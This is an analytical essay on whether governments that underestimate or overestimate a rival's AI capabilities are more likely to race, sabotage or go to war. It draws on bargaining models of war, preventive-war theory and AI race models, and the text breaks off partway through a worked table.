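# Is It More Dangerous to Underestimate or to Overestimate a Rival's AI?

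## What it means to misjudge a rival's AI

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and the United States and China in particular watch each other's progress closely. Neither can see exactly how capable the other's systems are, so each relies on estimates that can be wrong. A government underestimates a rival's AI when it believes the AI is weaker, slower to improve or less important than it is, and overestimates it when it believes the AI is stronger, faster to improve or more important than it is. Scholars of war have argued for decades about similar mistakes over armies and missiles, and analysts of AI now face the same question of which error does more to bring rivals into conflict.

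The question is hard because underestimating and overestimating a rival can both lead to war. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in his lecture notes *What Were They Thinking* that false optimism about winning a war can cause one, and so can false pessimism about one's ability to defend oneself. He adds that misperception sometimes prevents war, since a state that doesn't know it is insecure may never start a war it would have been tempted to start had it known. AI makes the question harder because "misjudging a rival's AI" covers several separate mistakes, and a government can overestimate its rival in one respect while underestimating it in another.

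### Four parts of an estimate

An estimate of a rival's AI has four parts: how capable it is now, how fast it is improving, the military and economic value of what the rival is building, and how long any lead would last. A mistake about current capability is a level error, and a mistake about the speed of improvement is a trend error.

The best-known recent error about the level of a rival's AI concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released two strong models, V3 and R1, in December 2024 and January 2025. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, senior officials of both the Biden and the Trump administrations said they were surprised. Yet Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly opened its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and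 Emerging Technology (CSET) found an example of the opposite error in 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. These experts tended to rate American military AI above what open sources supported, and some relied on outdated projections of US investment. If secret American programmes were ahead of the open record, however, the Chinese experts exaggerated less than it appears.

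The clearest illustrations of trend errors are hypothetical. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) includes a scenario in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud-computing service. In another, American spy agencies miss a powerful new model architecture and so believe China is moving more slowly than it is.

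The trend, or how fast the gap is closing, deserves separate treatment. Suppose that the follower, the state whose AI is behind, has a lag of eight months. If it closes one month of that lag each year, the leader stays ahead for eight years; if it closes four months a year, the leader stays ahead for two years. Analysts who agree about today's models can therefore disagree by six years about when the leader will lose its place.

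A state can also misjudge the value of a rival's AI. Researchers at RAND (2026), an American research organisation, describe national AI competition as several distinct races, including races to advance the technology, to turn it into military power and to adopt it across the economy. A state can lead in one and trail in another. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and integrates them better into command systems. If so, a leading state that looked only at its rival's slightly weaker models would underestimate their value to the rival's army. Overestimates of value are easiest to see in fears about nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and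 colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a government that expects its rival's AI to make such a strike possible is overestimating it.

How long a lead lasts depends on whether small advantages grow or fade. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes both possibilities. A lead could widen quickly once one side's AI automates AI research and each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. It could also stay small if the follower keeps stealing the leader's models. A follower has underestimated the leader if it counts on catching up and the gap widens instead, and has overestimated the leader if it takes a passing lead for a permanent one. A leader that expects its lead to last longer than it does has underestimated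 the follower.

### Overrating the rival and overrating the technology

A government can have an accurate picture of its rival's laboratories and still act on a mistaken belief about AI itself. Suppose its leaders know that the rival's best model is six months behind their own, and also believe that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will dominate the world. If that belief is false, they have overestimated the technology, even though they are right about the rival's progress.

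Testing a rival's models can correct a mistaken view of the rival, but there is no comparable test for beliefs about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because nobody has one to examine. Delaney similarly argues that espionage can track what a rival is doing, but that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder, and that Beijing might understand American development accurately and still be wrong about its consequences.

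How much a mistake about a rival's AI matters also depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If they think of AI as a useful tool for offices and logistics, a six-month error in estimating the gap hardly matters. If they think that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything, the same six months could look decisive. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might go to war to secure such an advantage or to deny it to a rival. Discussing their work in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) answers that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers therefore face an awkward choice about how forcefully to tell policymakers that the technology may be transformative.

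In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which may lower the risk of a war to prevent its development. But the same complacency may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes human control.

### What outsiders can and cannot count

Analysts of nuclear forces could count missiles, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues write, "escapes easy counting". Part of it is physical, though. Advanced chips come from a few factories, data centres are large buildings, and both use a great deal of electricity. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, suggests in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues that states could use records of computing power, hardware audits and patterns of energy use to check on one another without intrusive inspection.

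Much of the rest is knowledge. Algorithmic progress means gains from better methods rather than more chips, such as a new architecture, a more efficient training procedure, or a way to learn more from the same data. These methods may exist only in code and in the heads of a research team, and a developer can copy them, hide them or disclose only what it chooses. Very roughly, what a developer achieves in training is the product of its computing power and the efficiency of its methods. Outsiders can therefore count a rival's chips accurately and still underestimate or overestimate what it can achieve. Suppose they correctly count 10,000 chips. If the developer's methods need only a third of the computation that outsiders assume, their estimate is too low by a factor of three. If instead two thirds of the chips serve customers and never train a new model, the estimate is too high by the same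 factor.

Some of this uncertainty disappears when a company releases its model. Leading Chinese firms increasingly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. Outsiders can only infer what a model can do before its release, or if the company keeps it private. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that because China operates models it does not make public, the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than comparisons suggest. Outsiders also need time to assess a model after its release. The researcher Tim Fist told Congress that the first American reaction to DeepSeek relied on the company's own analysis of its capabilities, and asked for a government team that could predict what unreleased models can do from research papers, code and indirect signals.

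People who hold the evidence may also want to distort it. A state that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress, and companies at home may gain from exaggerating the rival's strength. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell the president that America must win the "AI War". The accompanying letter warned of China's surging capabilities. Claims made by interested parties may still be true, but their interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

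### A ladder of outcomes

Writers on AI rivalry often call an error "destabilizing" and leave the word to do a lot of work. It can refer to at least four outcomes, which form a ladder:

1. Racing: speeding up development, at some cost in safety or money, because of what a rival seems to be doing.
2. Export controls: legal limits on what a rival can buy, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them.
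3. Sabotage: covert or limited damage to a rival's AI projects, short of open war.
4. Military attack: open use of force against the rival.

Delaney's list of ways China might disrupt American AI runs from cyberattacks on data centres, through severed cables and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He thinks these become much less likely as they become more severe. Some strategists hope to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, a proposal they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

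States can also use force for different reasons. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, such as bombing a data centre because it may produce a dominant AI in two years. A preemptive attack is launched in the belief that the rival is about to strike, such as bombing its missile bases because the missiles seem ready to launch. Expecting a preventive attack can lead a state to launch a preemptive one. If a state thinks it is close to superintelligence and expects its rival to attack for that reason, it may decide to attack first.

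Evidence that a state would respond to a rival's AI with a mild step, such as racing, doesn't show that it would take an extreme one, such as attacking. The CSET researchers found that Chinese experts often cited their gap with the United States to justify faster investment, which bears on racing but not on whether anyone in Beijing would bomb a laboratory. Trump's remark that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call", which CSET also records, is also evidence about racing, not attack. The risks differ too much to infer one response from the other, because racing happens within a state's own borders, whereas attacking a nuclear power risks the attacker's survival. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless activity, though they allow that either might run that risk to stop the other from gaining a decisive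 advantage. Racing may still help to bring on an attack by giving the rival something to fear, but that link needs separate evidence.

### Four cases

The same error means different things to a leader, the state whose AI is ahead, and to a follower. A leader worries about losing its place, so overestimating the follower gives it a reason to act while it is still ahead. Michael Swaine (2022), a specialist on the Chinese military, argues that alarmist, worst-case American assessments of China's military as a whole, not its AI in particular, raise the danger of crisis and war. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worry about underestimation. In a report covered by the South China Morning Post, they warned that Chinese secrecy about military AI could someday bring "strategic surprise".

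A follower fears domination. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman observe in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state unable to keep pace in an arms race might try to disrupt its adversary's development. A follower that overestimates its rival, and wrongly believes it cannot keep pace, has the same motive. A follower can also underestimate its rival. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics prevail and are wrong, American superintelligence could leave China "blindsided".

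| Case | Danger | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader underestimates follower | Too little preparation, then alarm when a secret breakthrough comes to light | Center for a New American Security, in the South China Morning Post |
| Leader overestimates follower | Worst-case policies that bring on crises; sabotage of a harmless project | Swaine; AI Frontiers |
| Follower underestimates leader | Effort spent on the wrong kind of AI, then little time to respond | Delaney |
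| Follower overestimates leader | Faster investment to close a partly imaginary gap; attempts to disrupt the leader | CSET; *The Manhattan Trap* |

### The two rival claims

The case for fearing underestimation more is that a government that rates its rival too low sees no need to hedge, negotiate or set up channels for a crisis. Nothing corrects the mistake until a release or a leak exposes it, and leaders must then revise their whole estimate at once, when they have least time to think. They must decide whether the rival is pulling away for good, knowing that it cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength (theorists call this the commitment problem). Underestimation also makes a war look easier to win. Jervis (1988), citing the historian Geoffrey Blainey, notes that excessive military optimism often accompanies the outbreak of war, and AI is so hard to measure that both sides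 may expect to win. Fear of a strong rival, by contrast, gives a state a reason for caution. The state may waste money, but it can recover from that, whereas it may not recover from missing a breakthrough that gives the rival lasting dominance.

Those who fear overestimation most can reply that it leads states to act now against a threat that does not exist. Kreps draws on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot read each other's capabilities assume the worst, each response confirms the other side's fears, and striking early can come to look rational. Secrecy prolongs the error, because a suspicious government can take missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Swaine adds that inflating the threat weakens moderates in the rival capital. On this view, underestimation mostly leaves states too calm to bomb data centres.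 If a surprise later panics their leaders into striking, the cause is still overestimation, because they now exaggerate the threat.

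## How misjudged power leads to war in theory

Political scientists usually study the link between misjudged strength and war with the bargaining model of war. Most later writers start from the version in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argued that because war destroys things on both sides, two governments that could foresee how a war would end could agree to that result at once and share what the fighting would have destroyed. To explain why sensible governments fight, a theory must therefore explain what keeps them from making such a deal.

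### The bargaining range

Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence over a region, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The leader would win with a probability of 0.7, and war would cost each side 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the leader and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the follower. Both sides are therefore better off than in war with any deal that gives the leader between 0.5 and 0.9, which leaves the follower more than 0.1. Theorists call this interval the bargaining range. When the two sides agree on the odds, its width equals their combined costs of war, here 0.4.

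The bargaining range depends on how large the losses from war are relative to the prize, so beliefs about AI can change it. If leaders come to believe that AGI makes the prize ten times as valuable, the same destruction equals only 0.02 of the prize for each side, and the range shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. A deal still exists, but a much smaller mistake is enough to miss it. Overrating the technology can therefore bring two states closer to war even if they judge each other's laboratories correctly. The prospect of nuclear retaliation widens the range because it increases the expected losses.

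The result rests on two main assumptions, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the prize. Lasting dominance through AI may seem indivisible. Fearon answers that states can usually get around this problem by paying each other, linking one issue to another or even drawing lots, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really cases in which states cannot commit to a deal. That leaves two main reasons why rational states fail to settle within the bargaining range. They have private information and reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

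### One offer and a wrong estimate

Suppose the leader makes one offer, and the follower either accepts it or goes to war. A leader that knows it has a 0.7 chance of winning offers the follower 0.1, which is what the follower could expect from fighting, and keeps 0.9.

Now suppose the leader underestimates the follower and puts its own chance of winning at 0.9. It calculates that war would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to the follower, so it expects the follower to accept any terms and offers nothing. The follower can in fact expect 0.1 from fighting, so it fights, and the leader ends up with an expected 0.5 when it could have had 0.9 by offering the follower 0.1. There was still room for a deal, since even this overconfident leader would have accepted any share above 0.7, but it asked for too much.

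If the leader overestimates the follower and puts its own chance of winning at 0.5, it calculates that the follower could get 0.3 by fighting. It offers 0.3 and the follower accepts. The leader gives up 0.2 more than it needed to but avoids war.

Real governments are rarely so sure of an estimate. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the follower is weak, in which case the leader would win a war with a probability of 0.9, and a 40 per cent chance that the follower is strong, in which case that probability is 0.5. An offer of 0.3 satisfies either kind of follower and leaves the leader with 0.7. An offer of nothing gets the leader the whole prize if the follower is weak and a war worth 0.3 if it is strong, which averages 0.72. The leader therefore does slightly better by offering nothing and accepting a 40 per cent risk of war. If it were less than about 57 per cent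 confident that the follower is weak, it would do better to offer 0.3. Theorists call this the risk-return trade-off. Fearon proves a similar result for a state that knows the balance of power but not how much its rival minds the costs of fighting. If the state's own costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. So a leader can weigh the evidence carefully and still end up at war because the follower is stronger than it thought likely.

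The follower can also cause a war by underestimating the leader. If it believes that the leader's chance of winning is only 0.5, it expects 0.3 from fighting and rejects the leader's offer of 0.1. A leader that knew of this mistake would offer 0.3, because keeping 0.7 is better than a war worth 0.5, but the leader may not know. A follower that overestimates the leader accepts less than it could have won.

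### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

The follower in the example usually can't avoid a war just by telling the leader how strong it is, because a weak follower would say the same thing to get a better offer. Fearon shows that when states can say anything without penalty, the leader generally makes the same demand whatever the follower announces, and the risk of war does not change. To be believed, a state has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would not want to do, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, and some of these steps create a risk of war themselves. States also have reasons to hide their strength, since revealing it may spoil a military plan or give the rival time to prepare.

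Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japanese intelligence had given the army a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and Japan knew far better than Russia how much its own forces had improved. The Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan claimed about the quality of its army, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained how it planned to do so.

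AI gives states a partial way around this problem. When a state's companies publish an open-weight model, they provide stronger evidence of its strength than a speech would, but they also give away part of its advantage.

### A shrinking lead

The second obstacle appears when power is shifting. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who gets it in both. The leader has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, but that will fall to 0.5 in the second period as the follower catches up. As in Fearon's model, the follower, as the rising state, sets the terms.

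If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.7 of a prize worth 2, minus the 0.2 cost of war, or 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2. If it keeps the peace, the follower can give it at most the whole first-period prize, worth 1. In the second period, the follower will offer only what the leader could then get by fighting, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Peace is worth up to 1.3, so the leader doesn't attack.

Now suppose the leader overestimates how much the follower will gain and expects its own chance of winning to fall to 0.3. It then expects only 0.1 in the second period, so peace is worth at most 1.1 and it attacks. The follower would promise the leader 0.6 in each period to prevent this. It would then keep 0.8 in all, against the 0.4 it can expect from a war. But the leader has no reason to believe the promise, because the stronger follower would gain by breaking it in the second period, which is known as the commitment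 problem. Fearon stresses that the declining state in his model fears the peace it will later have to accept, not a later attack.

The same calculation covers other mistakes. In the table, the leader attacks when war now looks better than the best peace it can imagine.

| What the leader believes | Its chance now | Its chance later | War now | Peace, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | No attack |
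| Overrates the follower's trend | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Attack |
| Underrates the follower's level | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Attack |
| Overrates the follower's level | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | No attack |
| Misses the trend | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | No attack yet |

In this example, the errors that lead to war are underrating the rival's level and overrating its trend. A leader that believes the rival has already caught up has less reason to attack than one that believes the rival soon will. If the leader puts its present chance of winning at 0.6 or lower, it never attacks, however fast it thinks the follower is gaining, because war now would be worth no more than the 1 that the follower can offer at once.

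Missing the trend is safe only for a while. Unless something corrects the mistake, a leader that underestimates how fast the follower is gaining will come to underestimate how strong the follower is. In the second period, the follower will offer the leader 0.3, which is fair given the new balance. A leader that still believes its chance of winning is 0.7 will refuse, because it thinks it could get 0.5 by fighting.

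The example also exaggerates the role of error because it ends after two periods. Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods, each worth a fraction δ of the one before. The declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining state's cost of war. With the example's true numbers, the follower's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.002, so the leader attacks even though its forecast is accurate. War is worth 6.8 to it and peace at most about 5.3. When a rival can press its advantage for many years, a real and sudden decline is enough to cause a preventive war, and better intelligence would not stop it.

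Fearon does see one way to avoid war. The rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, since this can spare it an attack. Such limits are easier if the strength comes from a decision. In Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a political scientist describes a paper in which Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that power shifts large and fast enough to create a serious danger of war almost always result from a state's choice to build new military capabilities, and seldom from uneven economic growth. In the 1980s, Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States but chose not to build powerful militaries. Advanced AI falls somewhere in between, because a country may develop it for its economy and gain military power as well.

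### A follower that thinks it is falling behind

The state that fears decline may also be the follower, if its leaders believe that the gap is widening. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of winning now and the gap is in fact stable. War now is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 to it. The leader expects to give it 0.1 in the second period, so it offers 0.3 in the first. A follower that wrongly expects its chance to drop to 0.1 believes that it will get nothing later, so it wants the full 0.4 now and fights when it doesn't get it. The leader could have prevented this war by offering another 0.1 if it had known how much the follower feared decline. The war happens only because the follower overestimates its rival and the leader doesn't know that it does.

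Mistakes about the value of a rival's AI can make war more likely by exaggerating the advantage of striking first. Suppose the leader has a 0.9 probability of winning if it strikes first and 0.6 if the follower does. Each side must then get enough from peace to forgo a surprise attack, which narrows the bargaining range from 0.4 to 0.1. If the gap between those probabilities exceeded 0.4, the combined cost of war, no peaceful deal would hold. A government that overestimates how much AI would help a surprise attack may believe it is in this position. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves, and thinks they mostly make other causes worse by narrowing the range.

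### Guessing at a rival's progress

In Fearon's model, the follower grows stronger on a schedule that both states know. Rivals in AI have no such schedule. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) comes closer to their situation by leaving the shift in power to chance. Two states bargain over many rounds, and after each peaceful round either may acquire a new military technology. A state's odds of acquiring it depend on its technical skill and its spying. These odds never fall, and may rise, once the other state has the technology, because the latecomer then knows that it works and can try to steal it. Each state decides whether to go to war based on the shift in power it expects, which may never happen.

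The two-period example can illustrate this. Suppose there is an even chance that the follower makes a breakthrough, which would cut the leader's chance of winning to 0.3, and that otherwise nothing changes. On average the leader's chance later is 0.5, as before, and peace is worth up to 1.3. The leader should attack only if it puts the probability of a breakthrough above 75 per cent. If it wrongly puts the probability at 90 per cent, it attacks, although half the time no breakthrough would have happened. A leader that puts it at 10 per cent does not attack, and half the time is surprised by a breakthrough.

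Bas and Coe read the end of the American nuclear monopoly partly as a shock of this kind. President Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb and did not use force to stop it. They say some evidence suggests that he held back partly because his government expected the Soviets to need a long time, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Other historians stress that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to starting one. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, by contrast, Maori tribes that had just obtained muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe interpret these attacks as preventive, since the other tribes could soon have bought muskets too.

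They also qualify Fearon's claim that declining states fear a bad peace, not a later war. In his model, every shift favours the same side. If either side may get the next weapon, a state can reasonably fear war once one of them has it, which makes fighting now more attractive. Preventive war can break out even before either side has the weapon, especially if one is much more likely to get it.

In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state has imperfect information about another's nuclear programme. If the two cannot reach a deal, the first state waits to attack until the programme's success seems imminent. Whether it acts in time depends on when the programme makes progress and when the state learns of it. The rival may get the weapon first, or the state may attack a programme that was further from success than it seemed, as many people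 now think the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Poor information can therefore lead a state to either underestimate or overestimate a rival's progress.

Better information may not solve this problem. In the model, policies meant to delay programmes or improve monitoring can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that a state with good intelligence on a rival's programme can safely wait before acting, which makes the programme's early years safer for the rival. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that sabotage and missile defence may backfire, and reports Bas and Coe's conclusion that governments should judge each policy by its effect on each potential proliferator.

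Progress can also bring a deal. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when the other side believes it is close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal is enforced by the threat of immediate conflict, not just sanctions, but it must also be more generous to the state that gives up its programme. A state that expects such an offer will turn down an early one and continue its programme. For AI, this would mean that overestimating a rival's progress may lead a state to make concessions that the rival's actual progress doesn't yet justify, rather than to attack.

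### When the error comes to light

In the bargaining model, whether the leader has reason to fight depends on what it can expect from now on. A past mistake is not in itself a reason, although those who most fear underestimation worry about the moment the leader discovers that it has underestimated its rival.

In the table, the leader that underrated the follower's level put its chances of winning at 0.9 now and 0.7 later, and was about to attack. Suppose it then learns from the follower's new model that its chances are really 0.7 now and 0.5 later. War now is worth 1.2 to the leader and peace up to 1.3, so discovering its mistake prevents a war. The discovery would cause a war only if the leader also changed its forecast, for instance by deciding that a rival capable of such a surprise will soon cut its chance to 0.3.

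A single surprise is weak evidence for that second conclusion. Suppose American analysts believe that China's best models trail by twelve months, and a release shows that the lag is seven. The analysts can't tell from the release alone whether the lag has shrunk. If it was also seven months a year earlier, China has gained no ground, and the analysts have only corrected their estimate of the lag. If it was twelve months, China has closed five months of the gap in a year.

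For a misjudgment to lead to war, the state that made it must also discover it while there is still a chance to act. In the two-period example, a leader that learns the truth only in the second period can get 0.3 by fighting, and the follower offers it 0.3, so the leader has nothing to gain from war. Bas and Coe prove the equivalent for their nuclear model in an online appendix, showing that the two states always settle once the rival has the weapon. This may not hold for AI. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, but AI systems keep improving, so a government surprised by one model may think it still has time to stop the next.

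People do not always reason like the states in these models. Jervis draws on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which most people prefer a certain $10 to a 20 per cent chance of $55, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of losing $55 to a certain loss of $10. Since people measure losses from the position they have just held, Jervis expects leaders who have suffered a recent setback to take unusual risks to undo it. A government that thought it was two years ahead and learns that it is six months ahead has lost nothing it really had, but it may still feel the change as a loss. This is the best reason I can find in the theory to fear a sudden discovery even when it barely changes the forecast.

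### Can both sides expect to win?

Blainey, whom Jervis cites on military optimism, argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.9, the follower puts its own at 0.6, and each expects losses from fighting worth 0.2 of the prize. The leader then wants at least 0.7 of the prize and the follower at least 0.4, which adds up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. With these losses, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.4. Theorists call this mutual optimism. It means that at least one side is underestimating the other.

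Fearon asked how rational governments could disagree so badly. Two rational observers with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. Blainey attributed such disagreements to moods and nationalism. Secret information could explain them, but then each side should suspect that the other knows something it doesn't. Fearon also allows that war is complicated enough for analysts with the same facts to reach different conclusions about a new technology. He counts this as a limit on rationality, and it seems a likely source of disagreement about military AI, because nobody has seen how it affects a war between great powers.

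Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) proves that mutual optimism never leads rational states to war when both know that war is wasteful, war happens only if both prefer it to a settlement, and both can see it coming. Roughly, if the rival is also willing to fight, it probably has good reasons for its confidence, so a rational state should lower its estimate of its own chances.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that this setting lets either side impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war. No real state has that power. In the one-offer example above, the leader wanted peace on its own terms and the follower alone chose to fight. Slantchev and Tarar trace the link between optimism and war to the risk-return trade-off and costly signals. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, examined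 models in which either side can start a war, and found that mutual optimism is not sufficient for war and not always necessary. In a preventive war, for example, the two sides may agree perfectly about their strength.

For AI the reply seems the stronger argument, because one government can bomb a data centre on its own. Fey and Ramsay's inference that a rival who refuses to back down may know something is still good advice, but leaders seem not to follow it. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government saw its opponent stand firm in a crisis and concluded that its own chances in a war were worse than it had thought.

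None of this predicts particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war and another didn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Strength and hostility

The discussion so far has covered only misjudgments of a rival's strength. In 1983 the political scientist Jack Levy distinguished misperceptions of a rival's capabilities from misperceptions of its intentions, arguing that they lead to war in different ways. A state's willingness to fight depends both on how it expects the fighting to go and on what it expects from the rival if there is peace.

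Jervis tentatively concludes that war is especially likely when a state underestimates an adversary's strength and exaggerates the adversary's hostility. The two-period example shows why. In Fearon's model, the follower takes all it can once it is stronger and leaves the leader 0.3. If the follower would actually be content to leave the leader 0.5, peace is worth up to 1.5 to the leader, and a leader that assumes the worst undervalues peace by 0.2. Exaggerating hostility therefore has the same effect as overestimating the trend in power. Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats are dramatic and cooperation is easy to overlook.

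Jervis describes two ways that misreading a rival's intentions can lead to war. In one, which he associates with the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight. In the other, which he associates with the First, each side sees the other as a menace and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. To judge whether a misperception caused a war, he asks whether correcting it would have kept the peace. Hitler misread Britain and France, but Jervis thinks war would have come even if Hitler had understood them, since neither side would have made the concessions that peace required.

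Jervis also suspects that leaders' estimates depend on one another. He writes that a state is especially likely to strike if it thinks that it can win now, that diplomacy offers little and that its military position is getting worse. None of these beliefs implies the others, but leaders who are gloomy about diplomacy and the long run may exaggerate their chance of winning today, because otherwise they would see no way out. A government that overestimates how fast its rival is gaining could therefore come to underestimate how strong the rival is now. In the numbers above, a leading state that expects to fall to 0.3 and exaggerates its current position from 0.7 to 0.8 values war at 1.4 and peace at 1.1. Leaders in that state of mind would find either error harder to correct because, as Jervis notes, capability estimates are often a result of policy rather than the basis for it.

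## What models of technology races say about knowing the rival

The bargaining models explain when two states fight. But a government that misjudges its rival's AI is likely to change the pace of its own programme long before it considers force, and game theorists have a separate set of models for that choice. In these models, a developer that skips tests and rushes releases reaches powerful AI sooner, but runs a greater risk of a disaster, meaning an accident or a loss of control that harms everyone.

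### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report that much later work builds on, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

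Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is 2, the best possible team leads the worst by twice as much as any team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

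Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/µ = 1/2, so each team chooses s = µ/(2e), or full safety if µ/(2e) is more than 1.

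If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + e, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams cut corners that strong ones don't need to. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing if the leader wins and is ready to drop every precaution, so the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, equal to its lead. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower would get some benefit from a careful leader's success and is less tempted to gamble, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.6.

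Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the following chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information". In the second row, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner requires both teams to be weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, a reckless winner only requires the two teams to be close, which happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception in the third row, where enmity is lower and skill matters little. There, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

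### Being ignorant and being wrong

A team in this model that doesn't know the gap still has an accurate idea of how likely each possible gap is. A government that misjudges its rival believes something definite and false, so the model doesn't show that misjudging a rival is safe. Armstrong and colleagues do not study that case, and the calculations below extend their formula to it.

The leader again has a capability of 1.5 and the follower 1.2, so the leader's true lead is 0.3. Enmity is 0.5. If the leader knows its true lead, it chooses a safety of 0.6 and the follower chooses 0.3. Both then score 0.9, and the leader wins ties in the model. Now suppose the leader misjudges its lead by 0.2 in either direction while the follower judges it correctly.

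| The leader | Lead it believes it has | Safety it chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates the follower | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| Is right | 0.3 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
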